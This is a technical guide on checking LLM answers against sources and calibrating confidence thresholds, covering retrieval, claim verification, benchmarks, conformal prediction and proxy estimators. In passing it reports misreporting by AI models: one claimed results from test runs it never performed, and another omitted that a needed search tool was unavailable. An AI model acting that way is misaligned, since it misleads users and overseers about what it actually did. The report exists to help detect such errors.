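If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, no test of agreement between samples will catch it, and the model may also state high confidence. Catching the mistake requires evidence from outside the model. An API user can put source passages in the prompt before the model answers, or look up each claim in the finished text. Both approaches need only text access.

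### Retrieval before the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches the web or a document collection for material on the user's question and puts the best passages into the prompt. For a private collection, the program first cuts the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long. It then picks the passages that share the question's rarer words or have embeddings closest to the question's. The prompt also includes instructions to answer from the passages, cite the number of the passage behind each claim, and say so if the passages don't contain the answer.

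Retrieval helps most with facts that are newer than the model's training data or that were never public. The answer can still be wrong, because the model can misread a passage or fill a gap from memory.

Many providers sell web search as a tool that the model calls by itself, so the developer should check the log to confirm that a search took place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that counted how often a model's final message failed to mention that the search tool needed for the task was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

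### Splitting, searching and labelling

To check a finished answer, a program first has a language model split it into single claims and replace pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone. The program then searches for each claim and collects the best passages. A verifier, usually a second language model, compares the claim with the passages and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not found. The program corrects or deletes the claims that failed.

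The prompt should tell the verifier not to use its own memory as evidence. One possible wording is "Using only these passages, label the claim supported, contradicted or not found, and copy the words that decide it." String matching can then confirm that the copied words occur in the passages.

Suppose a model's answer about Darwin's book contains eight claims.

| Claim | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|
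| Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species* | Supported | Keep |
| It first appeared in 1859 | Supported | Keep |
| John Murray published it | Supported | Keep |
| The first printing was 1,250 copies | Supported | Keep |
| Darwin had sailed on the *Beagle* | Supported | Keep |
| That voyage ended in 1836 | Supported | Keep |
| The first edition contained the phrase "survival of the fittest" | Contradicted: the phrase first appeared in the fifth edition | Correct |
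| Murray read the manuscript on a train | Not found | Delete |

Six of the eight claims have support, so the answer's factual precision is 6/8 = 0.75. The claim about the train could still be true, so precision may understate how much of the answer is right. Correcting one unsupported claim and deleting the other leaves seven supported claims and a precision of 1.

Precision doesn't measure omissions, so cutting the answer down to its first claim would also give a precision of 1. If the reader needed 12 particular facts and the answer supplied six of them, its recall would be 0.5, and deleting claims couldn't raise it.

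Even with high precision per claim, most long answers can contain a mistake. If an answer makes 20 claims, each true with probability 0.95 and independent of the others, the probability that all of them are true is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. For 90% of such answers to be error-free, each claim would need a probability of about 99.5%. Real errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get several claims in the same answer wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers.

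OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking show a higher error rate per answer than per claim. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. If errors were independent, those figures would imply about seven claims per answer. Many ChatGPT answers contain more than that, so the errors probably cluster in some answers, although the two figures may not count exactly the same kinds of error.

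### The verifier's own error rate

OpenAI's figures came from an AI grader with web access, and graders make mistakes too. To measure a verifier's error rate, people label a sample of claims using the same passages, without seeing the verifier's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the share of supported claims that the verifier passes, $s$, and the share of unsupported claims that it passes, $f$.

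Suppose people label 200 claims and find 160 supported and 40 unsupported. The verifier passes 152 of the supported claims and 10 of the unsupported ones, so $s$ = 0.95 and $f$ = 0.25. It passes 162 of the 200 claims, which gives an estimated precision of 0.81, close to the true figure of 0.80. The estimate is close because the 8 supported claims it rejected nearly offset the 10 unsupported claims it passed. All 18 errors still matter to someone who uses the labels to decide which claims to keep or delete.

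If the same error rates hold on a new batch, where the verifier passes a share $q$ of the claims, the true share of supported claims is

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With $q$ = 0.88, this gives (0.88 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.90.

The same verifier's flags are much less reliable when errors are rare. At GPT-5.2's error rate, 1,000 claims would include eight wrong ones. The verifier would flag six of those, along with about 50 of the 992 right ones, so roughly nine flags in ten would be false alarms. With a strong model, it therefore makes more sense to send flagged claims to a second search or to a person than to delete them all.

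A verifier from another provider is less likely to share the first model's misconceptions. It may also avoid a small bias that Anthropic measured in Claude Mythos 5.1, which graded transcripts of bad behaviour 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when told that Claude had written them. The developer can also avoid this bias by not telling the verifier who wrote the claim. To test whether the verifier uses the source, the developer can change a fact in a passage, such as 1859 to 1869. If the verifier's label doesn't change, it is probably relying on memory.

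### Self-checking without sources

Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Verification in 2023. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers those questions without searching for sources, and revises the draft to match its answers. In the better versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat its mistakes.

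In one test, a Llama model produced lists, such as politicians born in a given city. The average number of wrong entries per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and precision doubled from 0.17 to 0.36. But the average number of correct entries also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

A model can get a check question right after getting the original wrong because it often stores facts it fails to recall. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in a context like the one where it would have appeared in training, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34% of them. With reasoning turned on, they still failed to recall 11 to 12%.

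Reasoning let models trained for it recover roughly 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 15% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Self-checking should likewise help less when the model lacks the fact than when it has the fact but missed it at first. Current models already do some of this checking in their reasoning, so a separate Chain-of-Verification pass probably adds less than it did in 2023. Models are also likely to have encoded a much smaller share of the facts in a company's internal records or last week's news than of those in Wikipedia.

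The form of the check question also matters. Calderon and Yona found that models struggled with questions that reversed the order in which the source text introduced two things, but had no extra trouble picking the right answer from a list. A self-check might therefore work better if it offers several candidates, such as Olympia, Seattle and Spokane. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argued that models are suggestible about subjects they know little about, so asking only "Is it Seattle?" is riskier.

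### Factuality scores with and without search

AA-Omniscience tests how well models recall facts without search in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% right and a net score of 67.

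Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined, or only partly answered, the other 9%. So when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score zero. Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, despite its much higher hallucination rate.

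Anthropic's own tests show the same trade-off. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score on Artificial Analysis' scale was 57, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Declined answers were a bigger problem on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google cleaned up from an OpenAI benchmark. The research group Epoch AI scores models by the share of questions they get right, so declining counts the same as a mistake. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that scores were hard to compare because Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that this is "a guessing game, not a test". Across the models it retested, the average share of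 declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores measure what a model can recall when it has to guess, not how often it misleads a user who lets it decline.

The FACTS benchmark's Parametric part tests recall, and its Search part tests answers found with a search tool. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* gives scores for two models from 2025. For 2026, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a SimpleQA Verified result, and Anthropic reports how Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

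| Model | Test | Search | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | No | 79% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | SimpleQA Verified | No | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | FACTS Parametric | No | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | FACTS Search | Yes | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | FACTS Parametric | No | 55.8% |
| GPT-5 | FACTS Search | Yes | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | BrowseComp | Yes | 83.7% |
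| Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | BrowseComp | Yes | 86.6% |

GPT-5 trails Gemini 3 Pro by about 21 points without search and by 6 with it, which suggests that search can make up for much of a model's weaker recall. But the two FACTS parts use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much search helps. That difference may understate the benefit, because the Search questions concern details or topics a model is unlikely to have learned in training.

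Models have also become better at using search. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Search and 35% fewer on FACTS Parametric. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calculated error rate was about 36% on each.

OpenAI tests factuality on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. In these conversations, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that error rates on such hard cases are much higher than in ordinary use. Selecting conversations in which older models failed may also exaggerate a newer model's improvement, because some of those failures happened by chance and even the same model might not repeat them.

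None of these tests compares a 2026 model with and without search on the same questions. A developer can run that comparison with a few hundred questions from the intended application.

### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation can link to a real page that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claim. For example, a model might cite a biography of Darwin for the size of the first printing of *On the Origin of Species* when the biography gives only the year. Readers who see a plausible link may not open it, so a citation that doesn't support its claim can do more harm than no citation.

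Two measures help distinguish citations that don't support their claims from missing citations. Suppose an answer makes eight claims, seven of which have one citation each, and five of those citations support their claims. Citation precision is 5/7, or 0.71, and the share of all claims with a supporting citation is 5/8, or 0.63. To compute either measure, the program has to open each cited page and give its text to the verifier, since the page's title and address aren't evidence for the claim.

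### Wrong and outdated sources

A verifier compares a claim with a passage, so it will mark a false claim as supported if the passage contains the same error. Old documentation often causes this. An answer that cited Google's old tutorial for the claim "Gemini returns log-probabilities" would pass the check, even though Gemini 3 models no longer return them.

The program can reduce this risk by storing each source's date, preferring first-hand pages, and including the date or version in the claim. Counting sources is less useful than it seems, because several news sites may have copied one press release. When good sources conflict, the answer should report the conflict.

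Search can also distort scores on the benchmarks that measure it, because some test answers have leaked onto the web. Anthropic found 11 more BrowseComp questions whose answers Opus 4.6, working with several agents, had reached in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right. The correction lowered the overall score by only about a quarter of a point, but scores on a private test set whose answers are online could be distorted much more.

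### True claims with no source

A "not found" result may mean only that the search was poor. ECLeKTic, a Google dataset, contains facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. An English search could easily miss such a fact, so the program should try other wordings and languages before reporting that it found nothing. If it still finds no source, it can keep the claim with a warning or delete it. Deleting enough claims to guarantee a chosen error rate also requires a calibrated threshold.

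Some claims have no source on the web, particularly a model's claims about its own work. In a coding session with no way to run code, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 rewrote a game's computer opponent and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had never run a simulation. To check such claims, an agent's verifier needs the log of the tools the model used, in addition to a search engine.

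### Splitting that loses context

Splitting a true sentence into separate claims can produce a false one. "GPT-6 Sol returns log-probabilities if its reasoning effort is 'none'" is true, but a splitter could shorten it to "GPT-6 Sol returns log-probabilities", which is false at every other setting. A splitter can just as easily drop words such as "not", "until" and "according to". Giving the verifier the original sentence along with the claim catches many of these errors.

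Splitting an answer into separate claims can hide an error when every piece is true but the connection between them is false. An answer might state that Darwin delayed publishing because he was afraid of the Church. Sources may confirm the delay and the fear without showing that the fear caused the delay, so the splitter should keep the causal link as a separate claim.

The number of claims also affects the score. If the splitter added four trivial claims to the Darwin example, such as "*On the Origin of Species* is a book", precision would rise from 0.75 (6/8) to 0.83 (10/12) with no change in the answer. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires the same splitter for both, with instructions to leave out trivial claims.

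## Setting calibrated thresholds for answering or abstaining

To use a confidence score to decide when to answer, a system needs a threshold, whether the model states the score or a program computes it from samples. The developer first has to choose how likely an answer must be to be right before the system gives it, based on how serious a mistake would be. Finding the scores that correspond to that probability takes graded answers from the intended use, because answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 may be right 90% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another.

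### The cut-off from costs

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs $c$ points and abstaining earns 0. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - c(1-p)$ points on average, so the threshold rule described earlier can start from the cost instead. Answering pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

An error cost of 1 gives a cut-off of 0.5, a cost of 3 gives 0.75 and a cost of 9 gives 0.9.

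Abstaining can also earn points, which raises the cut-off. If it earns $a$ points, answering gives a higher expected score only when $p > (c+a)/(1+c)$. For example, suppose the system can pass a question to an expert who is always right, but doing so deducts 0.4 points. Abstaining then earns 0.6, and with $c = 3$ the cut-off rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and every guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper that proposed stating a threshold in the prompt, argues that most benchmarks grade this way. They give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train and select models for high benchmark scores end up with models that guess confidently.

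A developer who compares systems by accuracy alone makes the same mistake. In the SimpleQA test that compared two answers, GPT-5's single answer had higher accuracy than the two-answer system. But with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the single answer loses 83 points per 100 questions, while the two-answer system breaks even.

### Collecting and grading answers

The labelled set should come from real user questions or the closest available substitute. The developer runs them with the same model version, prompt and settings as the live system, and stores each answer with its score and the date. People, or a verifier with a known error rate, then mark each answer right or wrong. The developer needs to decide in advance how to grade partly right answers and refusals.

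One part of the set is for fitting the mapping and the other is for testing it. The split should be by question, not by answer. If three sampled answers to the same question about Darwin go into the fitting part and two into the test part, the test results will look better than they should.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, $A$ and $B$, to the graded answers. For a raw score $s$, the estimated probability of being right is

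$$p = \text{sigmoid}(As + B)$$

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as the score rises. The table shows both methods applied to 100 hypothetical answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
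| 0.90 | 30 | 25 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The model's average stated confidence is 0.89, but only 74% of its answers are right. Answers at 0.95 are right less often than answers at 0.90, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both the combined rate of 80% (40 out of 50). The best-fitting Platt curve has $A = 7.87$ and $B = -5.85$.

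With an error penalty of 3 points, the cut-off is 0.75. Both mappings place it between the stated values 0.80 and 0.90, so the system should answer when the model states 0.90 or more. That earns 58 − 3 × 12 = 22 points. Comparing the stated confidence directly with 0.75 would also include the answers at 0.80 and earn only 10 points, while answering everything would lose 4.

Platt scaling is safer with few labels because it fits only two parameters. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but with few labels it also fits noise. Here, its value for the lowest group is based on ten answers.

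Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the score by a single adjustable number. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) reports that it lowered the calibration error of GPT-4.1's stated confidence from 0.322 to 0.016 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA. The smaller improvement on SimpleQA may be because dividing the log-odds can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a model states 0.9 on questions it gets right 40% of the time, no temperature will bring the score down to 0.4. Platt scaling can do this because its offset $B$ shifts the whole curve.

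### Errors that recalibration cannot fix

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the Brier score of a recalibrated score into three parts. Write $P$ for the raw score, $\tau$ for the mapping and $q(P)$ for the true share of correct answers at each raw score. Then:

$$\text{Brier} = N + I + \mathbb{E}\left[(\tau(P) - q(P))^2\right]$$

$N$ is randomness that nothing could predict. $I$ is the information about correctness that the question and answer contain but the score does not. A new mapping changes only the last term.

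In their example, a model assigns every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% right, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Recalibrating 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the Brier score only from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all $I$, because anyone who looked for unit conversions could tell which answers were wrong.

Recalibration can make a score almost perfectly calibrated even when it separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) recalibrated stated confidence on 1,953 answers to 20 benchmarks, about half of which were right. Isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.299 to 0.009, which is nearly perfect. The Brier score fell from 0.326 to 0.231, but giving every answer the same confidence of 0.52 would have scored about 0.25. AUROC rose only from 0.610 to 0.644, and a small rise like this can happen because merging groups turns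 some wrongly ordered pairs into ties. With such a score, very few answers may reach a cut-off of 0.75, so a system using that cut-off would abstain on most questions. Fixing this requires a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones, not more recalibration.

### Testing the mapping before use

The developer should record how many of the held-out questions the system answers, how many of those answers are wrong and how many points it earns. The developer should also report a margin of error for the error rate. For example, if 20 of 200 answers above the cut-off are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 15%.

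A new mapping should also beat the old one by more than luck would explain. Dey and colleagues test this with a betting scheme. Let $D_j$ be the new mapping's squared error on question $j$ minus the old one's, and $B$ the largest size that difference can have. The program starts with a stake of 1 and after each question multiplies it by

$$1 - s\,\frac{D_j}{B}$$

where $s$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The stake grows when the new mapping has the smaller error. If the new mapping is really no better, the expected stake never rises above 1, so the chance of it finishing at 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. A developer who adopts the new mapping only when the stake finishes at 20 or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of adopting one that doesn't help. The full method averages the final stakes for five values of $s$ and raises the bar when several mappings compete.

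Dey and colleagues replayed the choice 47,400 times. The betting method adopted a mapping that did better on separate test data in 43% of the replays, compared with 15% for a more conventional statistical bound. They also found that a lower Brier score doesn't always lead to better decisions about which answers to review, so the points earned are worth comparing too.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate for any score, however badly calibrated, under one assumption about the data, whereas recalibration gives only an estimate. In its usual form, conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses.

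Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and accepts a 10% error rate. For each question, the program computes 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the correct option, so a high number means the model did badly. It sorts the 99 numbers and takes the one at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration questions and $\alpha$ is the error target. Say the 90th smallest number is 0.83. For a new question, the program keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.17. If the model gives Olympia 0.80 and Seattle 0.15, only Olympia remains and the system can answer. If three options have 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, all three remain and the system should probably abstain.

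The rule works because the new question's number, when ranked together with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. Ties can only raise this chance. With fewer than nine calibration questions, the required rank doesn't exist, so the program would have to keep every option.

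The 90% guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions, the true rate varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 questions, this falls to about 1 point. The rate is also an average over all questions, so the prediction sets could contain the right answer 97% of the time in geography and 70% of the time in law.

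It also doesn't limit the error rate among the questions the system chooses to answer. If the misses make up 10% of all questions and all fall within the half that leave a single option, 20% of the answers users see will be wrong.

Free text needs a different score, because the right answer may not be among the candidates the model produced. One option is to score each wrong answer by the system's confidence in it and each right answer as zero. The threshold is then the 90th smallest of 99 such scores. If the system answers only when its confidence is above that threshold, the chance that it gives a wrong answer to a new question is at most 10%. This is again a share of all questions, so a system that answers 60% of them could be wrong in one answer out of six.

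### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the same idea to long answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). A program splits each calibration answer into claims and scores each claim, for instance by the share of other samples that support it. People mark the claims true or false. The answer's score is the highest score among its false claims, because a cut-off at that level would delete them all. An answer whose false claims score 0.4 and 0.7 gets 0.7, and one with no false claims gets 0.

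With 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, the cut-off is again the 90th smallest score. The program deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the cut-off, and the remaining text has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim. This guarantee applies to the whole answer, so it is much stronger than 90% precision per claim. Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80 to 90% on question answering and mathematics while keeping most of the original text.

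The method can satisfy its guarantee by deleting much of an answer, since even an empty answer contains no false claims. The developer should therefore also report how much text remains. Claims that depend on each other are another problem, because the program may delete a step in an argument and keep the conclusion.

### When the model or the questions change

Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from the same stream meet this condition if the same system answers them all. A new model version, an edited prompt or a new group of users breaks it, and the formula does not detect the change. If an update increases the share of right answers that fall below the old cut-off from 10% to 20%, the prediction sets will miss the right answer 20% of the time, while the program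 will keep reporting a 10% target.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression have the same weakness, although it isn't stated as a formal assumption. Each mapping is fitted to one model and one population of questions, so it may not hold if either changes. Requesting a dated model version, where the provider offers one, postpones a model change until the provider retires that version.

The developer can detect a change in the model by rerunning a fixed set of graded questions after every announced update, and also on a schedule in case an update was not announced. About 150 answered questions per run are enough to notice a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, but not from 10% to 13%. Grading a fresh sample of live answers from time to time is also worthwhile, because a fixed set can't reveal a change in what users ask. The developer can track the share of answers above the cut-off without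 grading any answers. A jump from 70% to 85% overnight means something has changed, but a steady share doesn't prove that accuracy has held.

When labels for the new situation are slow to arrive, Dey and colleagues propose training a separate correctness classifier on the old labelled data, running it on the new unlabelled questions, and fitting an isotonic mapping to its predictions. The classifier can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors cancel out at each level of the raw score. If it overestimates correctness throughout, the mapping will too, however many questions are used. Only labels from the new population can show whether this has happened.

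### Pinocchio

Another option is to train a separate model to predict whether the closed model's answer is right. Hayes and colleagues' Pinocchio is an 8-billion-parameter open model fine-tuned on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Its input is the question, the answer and, optionally, the names of the model and benchmark, and it outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Scoring an answer takes one pass through Pinocchio and no extra calls to the closed model. A version with 0.8 billion parameters ranked answers almost as well.

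Pinocchio reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new questions answered by the seven models, compared with 0.649 for the best single-call baseline that Hayes and colleagues trained on stated confidence and answer length. It averaged 0.814 on 13 models it was not trained on, including 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra.

These figures combine 20 benchmarks, so they partly reflect Pinocchio's ability to tell harder benchmarks from easier ones. Within single benchmarks, its AUROC averaged 0.793. When Hayes and colleagues compared only different models' answers to the same question, it was 0.726. A developer whose users all ask one kind of question should expect an AUROC closer to these lower figures. Removing the model and benchmark names also lowered the overall AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813.

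Pinocchio does worst on expert material. Its AUROC was 0.958 on LiveBench but 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the questions with images in Humanity's Last Exam, it was 0.557, barely above chance. Hayes and colleagues suggest that even correct answers to the hardest questions contain many qualifications, which tend to accompany mistakes on other questions.

Its ranking transfers to new models better than its probabilities do. On four unseen open-weight models, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.259 without adjustment. Refitting on 100 labelled answers lowered it to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression.

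Hayes and colleagues also imitate a medical service using 1,006 answers to science and general-knowledge questions, and report the error rates at several cut-offs. The last two columns of the table show the points per 100 questions when the cost rule is applied to those rates.

| Pinocchio cut-off | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Points, error cost 3 | Points, error cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
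| 0.5 | 59% | 19.3% | 13 | −55 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 13.2% | 24 | −16 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 10.4% | 25 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 34% | 7.7% | 24 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 4.1% | 23 | 16 |

The best cut-offs in the table, 0.7 and 0.9, are close to the 0.75 and 0.9 that the penalty formula gives. When the penalty for an error is 3 points, any cut-off from 0.6 to 0.9 gives about the same score, but when it is 9, a cut-off that is slightly too low turns a gain into a loss. The error rates may be too low, because some of the answers may come from Pinocchio's training data. There are 1,006 of them, about twice as many as the main held-out test contains for these benchmarks.

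### Correctness on similar past questions

Mbacke and colleagues instead use the labelled set as a reference. For each new question, their program uses embeddings to find the 20 most similar questions in the set and looks up how often the model got those right. If it got 14 of the 20 right, that suggests a probability of about 0.7 that it will get the new one right. A small classifier combines this record with the model's stated confidence and several scores computed from samples.

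On four datasets, the classifier had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.91 for three sizes of GPT-4.1, and its ECE was never above 0.040. Most of its ranking ability came from the scores it started with. For the full-size GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.632. Adding the record on similar questions raised it to 0.667, and adding the sampling scores, which required 20 extra answers, raised it to 0.782. The record on similar questions did more for calibration. Combined with stated confidence, it lowered ECE on SimpleQA from 0.325 to 0.088 without extra samples, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.183.

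The method needs a separate classifier for each task and many graded questions. The datasets in these tests had between 4,326 and 10,000 questions each. The method helps little when a user asks about something new, because even the closest past questions are not very similar.

### Small proxy models

If a closed model hides its log-probabilities, an open-weight model can compute its own for the closed model's answer. A very low probability is some reason to doubt the answer. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) tested this on GPT-4, which returned no probabilities at the time. The second model's probabilities did better than GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of 12 datasets, and a combination of the two did best on all 12. The combination scored 84.6%, compared with 80.5% for stated confidence. A random score would get about 73% on this measure, so it is not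 AUROC, where chance is 50%.

*Proxy Confidence* (2026) applies the idea to agents. An open-weight model with 14 to 32 billion parameters reads the context, the list of available tools and the action the agent chose, and scores the action with its own log-probabilities.

Some researchers first train the proxy to imitate its target. In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 answers from a closed model and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until a second network could hardly tell the two models' answers apart. With GPT-4 as the target, the proxy's AUROC averaged 0.732 across three sets of questions. But on TruthfulQA, the training raised the Llama model's AUROC only from 0.778 to 0.808. The proxy may also do worse on other tasks, because half of its training prompts came from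 the same kinds of task as the tests.

### Predicting success from the question alone

In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) feed each question to a small open-weight model and train a probe on its embedding of that question to predict whether a stronger closed model will answer correctly. Since the probe doesn't need an answer, a system can run it before the closed model responds and send hard questions to a person or a search tool. But the probe gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't choose between "Olympia" and "Seattle".

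With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA but only 0.643 on MMLU. It was weaker on questions that need a lot of reasoning and transferred poorly between datasets. Zhu and colleagues recommend it only for the kind of question it was trained on.

| Estimator | What the developer has to supply | Where it transfers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | Nothing to start, about 100 labels to recalibrate | Expert-level questions. Its probabilities are also off on new models |
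| Record on similar questions | Thousands of graded answers from the same task | Other tasks, and questions unlike any in the set |
| Proxy trained to imitate the target | About 1,000 of the target's answers | Probably tasks unlike its training prompts. A new target needs new training |
| Probe on the question alone | Graded answers from the target | Other datasets, and questions that need long reasoning |

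For most developers with a few hundred labels, the sensible first step is probably to recalibrate a score they already have and test Pinocchio on the same questions. The other estimators need more data, more work or both.

### Auditing calibration through logit bias

The last method works on the closed model's own probabilities, even when the API doesn't return them. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows that logit bias can reveal whether a hidden probability is above a chosen threshold.

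The model has to answer a true-or-false question with a single token, "A" for true or "B" for false. Let $S$ be its hidden probability for "A" when only these two tokens count. The user chooses a threshold $t$ and adds this bias to the logit of "A":

$$b = -\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If the server always picks the most likely token, the model writes "A" exactly when $S \geq t$. For a threshold of 0.8, the bias is −1.39. When $S = 0.9$, "A" leads by 2.20 in log-odds. The bias reduces that lead to 0.81, so the model still writes "A". When $S = 0.7$, the lead is only 0.85, so the bias switches the answer to "B". The user also adds a bias of 50 to both tokens to stop the model from writing anything else.

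One call per question is enough to estimate the Brier score of the whole set. The user draws a random threshold for each question. With $Y = 1$ if the statement is true and $Q = 1$ if the model wrote "A", the question contributes

$$2\left[\,Y(1-t)(1-Q) + (1-Y)\,t\,Q\,\right]$$

Suppose the statement is true and $S = 0.7$. A threshold below 0.7 contributes 0, and a threshold of 0.8 contributes 0.4. The average over all thresholds is $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$, which is the squared error the user could compute if the probability weren't hidden. The value from a single question is very noisy, but the noise averages out over many questions.

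Plaud and colleagues simulated a restricted API using four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In six of eight tests, their method estimated calibration error more accurately than any other method that used one call per question. With 1,024 calibration questions, it also achieved over 98% of the benefit of ordinary temperature scaling. Estimating each hidden probability from repeated queries needed about five calls per question to do as well. Swapping the letters "A" and "B" changed Mistral 7B's probability for the same statement by 23 percentage points on average, which is a reason to assign the letters at random.

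The audit measures calibration over a set of questions and doesn't give a confidence score for any one of them. But a developer can still use a single biased call to make a decision. Once the developer knows which raw probability corresponds to the cut-off, they can set $t$ to that value so that the model writes "A" only when its probability is high enough.

Few current APIs meet the requirements, which are logit bias, a temperature of 0 or some other way to get the most likely token, and an answer with no reasoning before it. The settings described earlier rule out GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and probably Gemini 4. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning effort set to "none", are the most likely candidates. A developer would first need to test whether they accept logit bias, for instance by asking the model to write "A" with a bias of −100 on that token.

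Those two models also return log-probabilities at the same setting, so the audit is unnecessary for them. The audit would be most useful on an API that accepts logit bias but hides log-probabilities, and none of the three providers' flagship models clearly fits this description. The result would also apply only to the model with reasoning turned off, which may be calibrated quite differently from the version users normally see.

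## What internal access adds and how to obtain it

A probe on a model's activations gives another confidence score with almost no extra computation per answer. Whether that score justifies getting access to the activations depends on how it compares with text-only scores, both on questions like those the probe was trained on and on new kinds of questions.

### Probes and text-only scores on the same answers

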